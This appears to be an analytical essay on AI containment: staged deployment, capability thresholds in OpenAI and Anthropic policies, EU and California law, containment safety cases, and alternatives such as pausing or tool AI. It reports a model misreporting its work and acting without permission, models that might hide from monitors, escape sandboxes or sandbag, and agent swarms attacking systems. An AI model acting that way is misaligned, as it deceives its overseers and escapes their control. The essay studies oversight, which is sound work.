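OpenAI described its current three-stage approach in November 2026. In the research stage, staff train and test a model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, the public and other organisations use it. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can let a model in internal deployment use more of the internet, Slack, OpenAI's code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI has four layers of protection and changes which ones it relies on as the model's access grows.

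| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Tools inside a sandbox, without the live internet | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to, such as their own computers | Alignment and system-level controls |

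OpenAI considers a model's alignment least certain during training, so it starts with strict barriers and loosens them later, as biologists do with an unfamiliar microbe.

Even in the research stage, though, OpenAI judges whether the protections together are enough for the model's capabilities and access, as it does at every other stage. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026 OpenAI applied its strictest isolation to Astra, a new line of models, because Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI already monitored training and tests with tools more closely for any model at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the critical level, it extended this monitoring to everything Astra did with tools.

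This monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed on hold until staff could move them to stronger environments. Given the added expense and delays, it makes sense for a developer to match containment to each model's abilities instead of giving every model the strictest version.

A review can also stop a model because of how it tends to behave. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Such habits matter more after release than in a sandbox, because customers then decide much of what the model can access.

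One weakness of staged reviews is that the evidence for widening a model's access comes from a time when it had less. If a model has only worked in a sandbox, reviewers have to guess how it will behave with real messages and live systems. In 2026, during limited internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI found failures that its earlier tests had missed. The invoice agent's owner would face the same problem when the agent moved from a simulated bank to the real one, and could reasonably keep the payment cap very low for the first month.

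### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would test for and reduce severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies in 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at High significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). A model at Critical creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

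| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training to create known threats | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help when connected to the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Does the same to many well-defended critical systems using unknown flaws, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
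| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time for several months |

If a model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release, because a model that dangerous could do harm from inside the company. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are.

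Cybersecurity differs from the framework's other risk categories because the skills that make a model dangerous to other people's computers also help it escape its own sandbox. OpenAI warns in the framework that a model able to act alone for long periods and get past sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. So when OpenAI measures hacking ability, it also learns something about how far it can trust its barriers. This is presumably why the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High in cybersecurity is used at large scale inside the company, but has no such rule for biology.

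Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance, given the right tools and access. OpenAI still released it, with stronger safeguards. The company had written in April 2025 that it expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. Help Net Security reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was planning an update to the framework that would cover training and deployment together and take more account of the environments in which models operate.

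A developer can set a threshold only for an ability that someone has identified. OpenAI tracks an area only if it can describe a plausible route from the ability to severe harm and can build tests that correspond closely to the danger. Both conditions are sensible for a policy that people have to carry out, but they exclude unknown kinds of ability, which are the best reason for wanting containment.

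The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns the automation of research. The fourth is unusual because it combines ability with access. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A company could therefore cross this threshold by connecting an existing model to more of its systems, or stay below it by not giving the model that access.

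This is probably the closest either company's policy comes to treating limits on access as an alternative to limits on ability. Anthropic also expects the argument for safety to change as models improve. At first a developer may be able to rely mostly on the model's inability to carry out serious sabotage. As that becomes harder to show, the developer would add internal barriers, code review, monitoring and evidence about the model's propensities. The argument would then depend more on containment because the developer is less sure what the model can't do, but the developer would still test whether the model could sabotage something unnoticed.

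Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how firmly they tie safeguards to thresholds. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that stricter measures by one company may not help if rivals don't adopt them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it made this change, but didn't lower any existing safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor. Under both policies, how well a developer contains a model can depend on other companies' actions as well as the model's capabilities.

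### Presuming what nobody can rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, without having established that Opus 4 needed them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not rule it out for Opus 4, so it acted as though the model had reached the threshold.

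OpenAI announced a similar plan in December 2025, when it said it would prepare as though each new model might reach the High level of cybersecurity capability. Scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for another model in November, so a company that waited for proof might have got it too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the company has treated models as past a threshold without direct evidence when it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it.

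Presumption reverses the burden of proof. Suppose there is a 30% chance, before any testing, that a new model has some dangerous ability. Suppose also that the tests detect the ability 80% of the time when it is present and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 8%.

A developer who adds extra safeguards only after a positive test would now release the model without them, while one who presumes the ability would keep them until better tests brought the 8% down to a tolerable level. The second policy depends much less on the tests, because failing to detect the ability does no harm while the safeguards are in place.

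Some of the safeguards for Opus 4 would work at any level of ability. Anthropic limited the rate at which data could leave the computers that hold the model's weights, which makes theft slow because the files are large. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, a thief, however skilled, would need 100 days unless they could compress the files or defeat the limit.

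Other safeguards work only against the ability a developer presumes the system has. Anthropic was able to train filters to catch requests for help with weapons because specialists had already described what such requests would look like. A developer can't train a filter for an ability that nobody has thought of, so it still has to decide which abilities to presume, based on earlier tests and experts' judgements about what could go wrong.

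The developer also has to decide what level of each ability to presume. When Anthropic presumed that Opus 4 had reached one level, it relied on tests to rule out the next. OpenAI likewise assumed High, not Critical, in its December plan. Presuming Critical for every model would have meant halting development until the company had specified suitable safeguards. A developer that presumes one level therefore still has to test for the next, and it may soon be unsure whether a model has reached it. Eight months after announcing its plan, OpenAI was treating Astra as possibly Critical, and 25 days later it decided that Astra was Critical.

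Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. It had promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on judging correctly whether a model had crossed the threshold.

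By November 2026, Anthropic was presuming abilities that no existing model had shown. Its threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and automation could plausibly account for much of the change. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to have reached the threshold, though it was uncertain. Acting on a forecast gives a company time to prepare, but makes it depend on predictions of ability as well as tests.

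### What the law asks

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix lists sources of risk under three headings:

- capabilities, such as hacking, manipulating people or evading human oversight;
- propensities, such as a tendency to seek power or to resist changes to its goals;
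- affordances and related conditions, such as access to tools, computing power or physical infrastructure, and the amount of human oversight.

The division matches the terms used here fairly closely, and it shows that limiting access addresses only part of the risk. A developer who took away a model's tools would remove one item under affordances but would still have to consider everything under the other headings.

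The code gives capabilities a larger role when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer has to define risk tiers in terms of what the model can do, though it may also use propensities and other measures. At least one tier must be a level that the model hasn't reached. So a signatory can't argue from containment alone, because it has to name something dangerous that its model can't do.

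OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet the code, has three tiers each for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. The top tier for cyber attacks has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra met, so OpenAI would seem to need a higher tier for Astra and its successors. The top tier for loss of control describes a model that can hide from monitoring and gather resources despite active countermeasures. This ability is useful to measure because it is defined by how the model would fare against containment, although OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

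Manipulation is an exception. OpenAI thinks measures such as monitoring after release may address it better than testing the model beforehand. In this area, where it trusts measurements of ability least, the company proposes to monitor how people use the model rather than confine it. This is understandable, because a chatbot has to talk to people to be useful.

The code's security section treats a model that might steal its own weights as a kind of insider threat, alongside disloyal employees. Signatories must guard against both, and the required measures include sandboxes. This is a direct legal use of containment, and it applies without proof that the model would try to escape.

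California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and what they do if it does. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also explain how they manage risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model evades their oversight, and must report serious incidents to the state.

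SB 53 doesn't set capability thresholds or require a sandbox. A developer could write a framework that relied heavily on containment, as long as it also described its own capability thresholds and then followed the framework. The law depends on developers to choose good thresholds and safeguards, and uses public disclosure and fines to hold them to those choices.

The law's threshold is based on computation, not on a model's abilities or access. It would exclude a smaller model that controls a power station but could include a larger one that never left a sealed laboratory. An advantage of using computation is that a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model. But according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below the threshold.

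### A safety case built on containment

A developer who wanted to rely on containment would have to turn it into a safety case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* outlines one. To show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, the company can argue that the model can't act alone, that its values are good, that it follows instructions, or that overseers would stop it. It can also argue from "system architecture", meaning that the model lacks the access it would need to do the harm.

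The framework allows one or more of these arguments for each known route to harm, so containment alone could satisfy it. But OpenAI has to identify those routes first, and it concluded after July 2026 that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

The evidence for the containment argument also includes tests of ability. OpenAI proposes attacking its real barriers and also running "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past barriers that are easier to exploit. Escapes from the real barrier may be too rare to measure, but successes against an easier one should appear earlier. If three successive models beat the easier barrier 0%, 5% and 40% of the time, the developer knows that the relevant skill is growing while the real barrier still holds. The method assumes that the real barrier calls for more of the same skill and that the model isn't underperforming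 on purpose. If that is a possibility, OpenAI says it would find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

For a model in training, the full case might contain these claims.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Does it depend on the model's abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has no connections except those on the list | An inventory, and a program that tries other routes | No |
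| The model can't break through the barriers | Attacks by the strongest available models; canary evaluations | Yes |
| The model can't talk staff into helping it | Rules on who reads its output; tests of persuasion | Yes, if anybody reads it |
| Monitors will notice an attempt in time | Replays of past incidents; tests of how well the model hides its actions | Yes |
| Staff can stop the model once they notice | Drills with the stopping system | Mostly no |
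| All of this will still be true at the next review | A forecast of how much the model will improve | Yes |

Four of the six claims depend on what the model can do, but only on its ability to break out, persuade, hide and improve. The case doesn't depend on whether the model could design a pathogen, provided that it can't get the design out or persuade anybody to make it. Developers can therefore concentrate their testing on those four abilities.

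Anthropic's argument about misalignment has a similar mixture of claims, though it covers models in use as well as in training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Later claims concern the models' propensities, the measures that would limit the damage, and whether Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong.

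Anthropic's closest claim to a pure containment argument is that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned everywhere without anyone knowing. It considers this only "somewhat likely", so it relies heavily on its separate claim that such a model is very unlikely to exist. The limitations it lists include that its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that abilities may change suddenly with scale.

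A safety case also needs an expiry condition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording the foreseeable circumstances in which its reasons for accepting a risk would stop being valid. For a case built on containment, one obvious circumstance is that a new model does better on the canary evaluations than the models that previously attacked the barrier. OpenAI has also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents covering technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would at least require developers to write down their assumptions while they could still stop the run.

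Outsiders are beginning to check such arguments. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI then announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will study whether selected models could secretly work against their developers and, if so, whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models as they train. As ITPro describes them, all four assignments concern the models or the people and programs that monitor them, and none tests the sandbox.

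## What else could follow from not knowing?

Even if nobody fully knows what an AI system will be able to do, containing it may not be the best response. The invoice agent's owner could instead choose not to use an agent, wait a year for better tests, put the effort into making the company harder to defraud, or buy a simple program that can only read invoices. People have proposed equivalents of all four for frontier AI, but each requires some knowledge that containment doesn't.

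### Refusing to build

If nobody can put a limit on a system's abilities, perhaps nobody should build it. Building it and relying on containment means betting that people will survive if the barrier turns out to be too weak. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, argued that they would not survive this with superhuman AI, because the first serious mistake would kill everyone who might have learned from it. He thought that making such systems safe could easily take 30 years, half the time it had taken to get from the idea of AI to the models of 2023.

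More careful builders wouldn't solve this problem. "Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a joint international project to a meeting of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold however well they cooperate.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that once a company has spent a fortune on a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and somebody may leak or steal the system. He therefore calls it "a dangerous road" to develop systems first and judge their safety afterwards. Babcock and colleagues designed their container for that approach, so his objection applies to containers for testing in particular.

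Aguirre also doubts that people could control a superintelligence. He cites Ashby's law, which holds roughly that if a system can vary in many ways, whatever controls it needs as many settings, and he compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The argument is persuasive about steering a superintelligence, but a payment cap doesn't steer the agent. It has one setting and rules out one outcome, so it doesn't need to match the agent's complexity.

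Refusal is difficult because a ban has to define what it forbids before anyone has built it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", and somebody would have to judge which systems those are. Aguirre would forbid the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Because those are hard to measure, he would enforce the ban mainly by capping the computation used to train and run a model. Few companies make the necessary chips, and the chips could be designed to connect only to others on an approved list.

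Computation is a poor guide to capability, though, and Aguirre accepts that a cap might not last. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of frontier models, a cap left unchanged for three years would then allow a model that would have needed about 16 times (2.5³) the permitted computation when the cap was set.

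A government could set the cap very low to allow for this, but that would also forbid many harmless systems. It would also have to know what everyone else was doing. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes a treaty with an international body to monitor AI development, but acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to distinguish benign from dangerous AI. The invoice agent's owner can cap its payments without making that distinction or inspecting anyone else.

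### Slowing down

Slowing down is meant to reduce ignorance about what AI systems will be able to do, whereas containment is a way of living with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study these behaviors directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well.

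Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Free Press Journal, they would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December that using loss as a limit has three drawbacks. Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence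 that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The second drawback is that a high loss doesn't guarantee low capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z because it gives every token containing Z a probability of zero. Loss is an average of −log p, so a single such token in the test text makes the loss infinite. The model could be extremely capable and still comply with any perplexity limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

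Kaplan suggests tracking more than loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the proposals:

- an index of what models can do after all their training;
- direct tests of whether they can evade monitors;
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research;
- outside auditors who work inside the companies;
- a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor.

Common Dreams reports that the delay in Amodei's proposed legislation would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

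Most of these proposals depend on measuring capability, which is the knowledge that containment is supposed to make less necessary. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound. A capability index is better, but it can't include abilities that nobody has thought to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A fixed delay, such as 90 days, requires much less knowledge, but someone still has to decide which models it applies to and whether it is long enough.

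Another way to avoid measuring models is to limit the work that improves them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, let an auditor check those disclosures, and cap the share that goes to capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they argue that governments should use it to agree on something more durable.

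The cap requires a definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They note that the simplest rule would be to count everything a company does. Like default deny, this rule would let the regulator restrict work without understanding it, but it would also restrict useful work such as safety research.

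Larsen and colleagues warn that if a limit stops companies from using the better algorithms they keep finding, progress could be very fast once the limit ends or somebody breaks it. They still favour a limit on loss, because the extra time is valuable and others could improve the standard later.

### Hardening the world

Soon after OpenAI's July incident, Bruce Schneier drew a different lesson from it in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, arguing that attempts to control AI are futile and that policy should turn to defence. The Czech company Aisle had reproduced the flaw-finding results of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model with a smaller, cheaper model and better software around it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which rivals the best American models and which anyone can download and run without safeguards. Schneier put any remaining American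 lead at a few months.

Controls can also hurt people defending themselves against an attack. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese model to analyse the attack. They could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models because both companies restrict their models' use for cybersecurity.

Schneier calls several measures futile, including export controls, restrictions on who may use a model, mandatory kill switches and pauses in research. Most of these are meant to keep other people from gaining an ability. A company that limits its own agent has a more modest aim, and the spread of Kimi K3 doesn't weaken the invoice agent's payment cap. The cap is also a form of hardening, because it limits a stranger's agent too.

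But defenders have to know what needs protecting. The developer of a model that can't reach the outside world doesn't need to know which hospital has an outdated server, but someone who wants to harden the world has to find that server and all the others like it. If 100,000 small firms use software with the same flaw and 99.9% of them fix it, an attacker still has 100 targets. Defenders also need some idea of what attackers can do, which changes as models improve. Schneier expects newer models to attack software that older ones wrote, so he wants defenders to have the most capable models available.

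Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in 2024 that restricting AI capabilities gets harder as the cost of developing them falls, so societies should also adapt by learning to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses. For example, criminal penalties might deter some attempts at invoice fraud, a phone call to the supplier might stop others, and insurance could cover the remaining losses. Insurance doesn't require anyone to know how the agent committed the fraud, although the insurer will want to know how large the loss could be.

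Emergency planners need to recognise an emergency, which is hard when they don't know what to look for. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found the same lack of consensus about dangerous capabilities that Stix and colleagues describe, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Companies' published safety frameworks contain no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Schneier admits that there are "no good answers", but the RAND researchers recommend shared definitions, agreed procedures for raising the alarm and regular exercises. They also warn that containment may come too late if a system has already gained control of significant resources.

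### Building in the limits

Another possibility is to build systems whose limits people know because they designed them. A small program trained only to find the supplier, amount and order number on a scanned page would do much of the invoice agent's job without being able to write letters or software. It might still misread an invoice, but it couldn't try to persuade the clerk, because it could output only those three fields.

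Aguirre proposes a version of this for powerful systems and calls it Tool AI. A tool could have one or two of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, but not all three. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold can be better than any person at that task without planning anything.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would keep generality and intelligence but remove agency, so that it would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so the system would give probabilities instead of confident guesses. It could help scientists with research and check other AI systems. For example, before the invoice agent made a payment, a Scientist AI might estimate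 the probability that it would cause harm, and other software would block the payment if that probability was too high.

This approach goes furthest towards removing the problem, since a system without goals has no reason to try to escape. But it also requires the most knowledge about the system. Its builders have to know that training produced the limits they intended and nothing else, which is difficult with current methods because developers train a model without specifying how it will work inside. This is fairly easy to show for a program with three output fields, but much harder for a Scientist AI, which would have to understand people and their plans to predict them.

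A system built around a model may also not share the model's limits. Anyone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent with a simple program that repeatedly asks it which action is most likely to achieve some goal and then carries out the answer. Schneier emphasises how much this surrounding software can add, and Aisle's results with a smaller model are an example. People may also act on answers that they can't check, as Alice does in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. A Scientist AI would therefore still need limits on what people and programs could connect to it.

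### Where the disagreement lies

Most of these writers agree that current methods can't establish everything a frontier model can do. They disagree more about what happens when someone misjudges a model's capabilities.

Yudkowsky expects the worst case to be that everyone dies, and Aguirre considers human extinction possible. Amodei also worries about catastrophe, but his most near-term example is smaller. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Schneier writes mainly about cyberattacks, which he calls the new normal. Unlike extinction, frequent attacks are something a society can adapt to after they start.

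The severity of the worst case also affects whether people can learn from a first failure. Suppose a barrier has a 2% chance of failing with each new generation of models. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The invoice agent's owner can easily accept that risk if a failure costs €10,000, and can repair the barrier afterwards. If the first failure kills everyone, the same risk is intolerable and no one can repair the barrier. The failures of 2026 were survivable, and OpenAI and Anthropic learned a great deal from them. This supports containment for models of roughly that ability, but Yudkowsky would reply that it is little evidence about a model able to do much more harm.

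They also disagree about whether others will build dangerous systems anyway. If others do, one company's refusal might change little, and Schneier's case for defence gets stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry about more reckless builders, so they want a worldwide ban. Aguirre thinks such a ban could work because so few companies make advanced chips. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

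ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If so, delaying the release of American models would also slow their Chinese competitors, and an American slowdown might shrink the lead less than many people expect. But the estimate doesn't settle how large a lead is enough. Qian put that question to people in Washington and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. If the implicit answer is always "larger", no lead will ever seem large enough to justify slowing down.

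### Starting now and building further

Defenders of containment can reply that people can use it without settling these disagreements. The invoice agent's owner can ask the bank for a cap today, without waiting for a treaty, a better benchmark or a new kind of model. Containment also combines with all four alternatives. A country that bans the most dangerous systems will still want barriers around the ones it allows. Developers who slow down to study their models need somewhere safe to study them. The bank's cap also protects against outsiders, and a system with built-in limits may have abilities its designers didn't intend.

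Critics reply that containment may not stay a supplement, because a developer who trusts the sandbox may build a system that would otherwise have seemed too dangerous. Suppose a company without good containment would build one risky model, with a 1% chance of disaster. Containment cuts the chance to 0.2% per model, but the company now feels safe enough to build ten. The total risk is about 2%, double the original, even though the barrier works as well as the company believes. If the company overestimates the barrier, the risk is higher.

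The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky regards talk of "safe labs" as a distraction from a global ban. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how the company would find this out or why it would then stop. He also worries that safety tests and audits will have no binding effect. A successful sandbox test could have the same weakness if the company would have gone ahead whatever the result.

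It is hard to tell how often false assurance changes what developers do. OpenAI resumed frontier training in October 2026 after strengthening its barriers, which fits the critics' account. But AI companies had been building more capable models for years with weaker barriers, so they probably would not have stopped without better ones. The objection also applies to the alternatives, since a 90-day delay or a non-agentic design could reassure developers just as much, with as little justification.

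The risk is probably greatest when a good record under tight limits becomes the reason for loosening them. If the invoice agent works for a year under its €10,000 cap without making a false payment, the owner may feel ready to let it handle payroll too. But, as with OpenAI's staged reviews, that record comes from a time when the agent had less access. The owner could guard against this by writing down, before the year begins, what evidence would justify more access and what would lead the company to stop using the agent.
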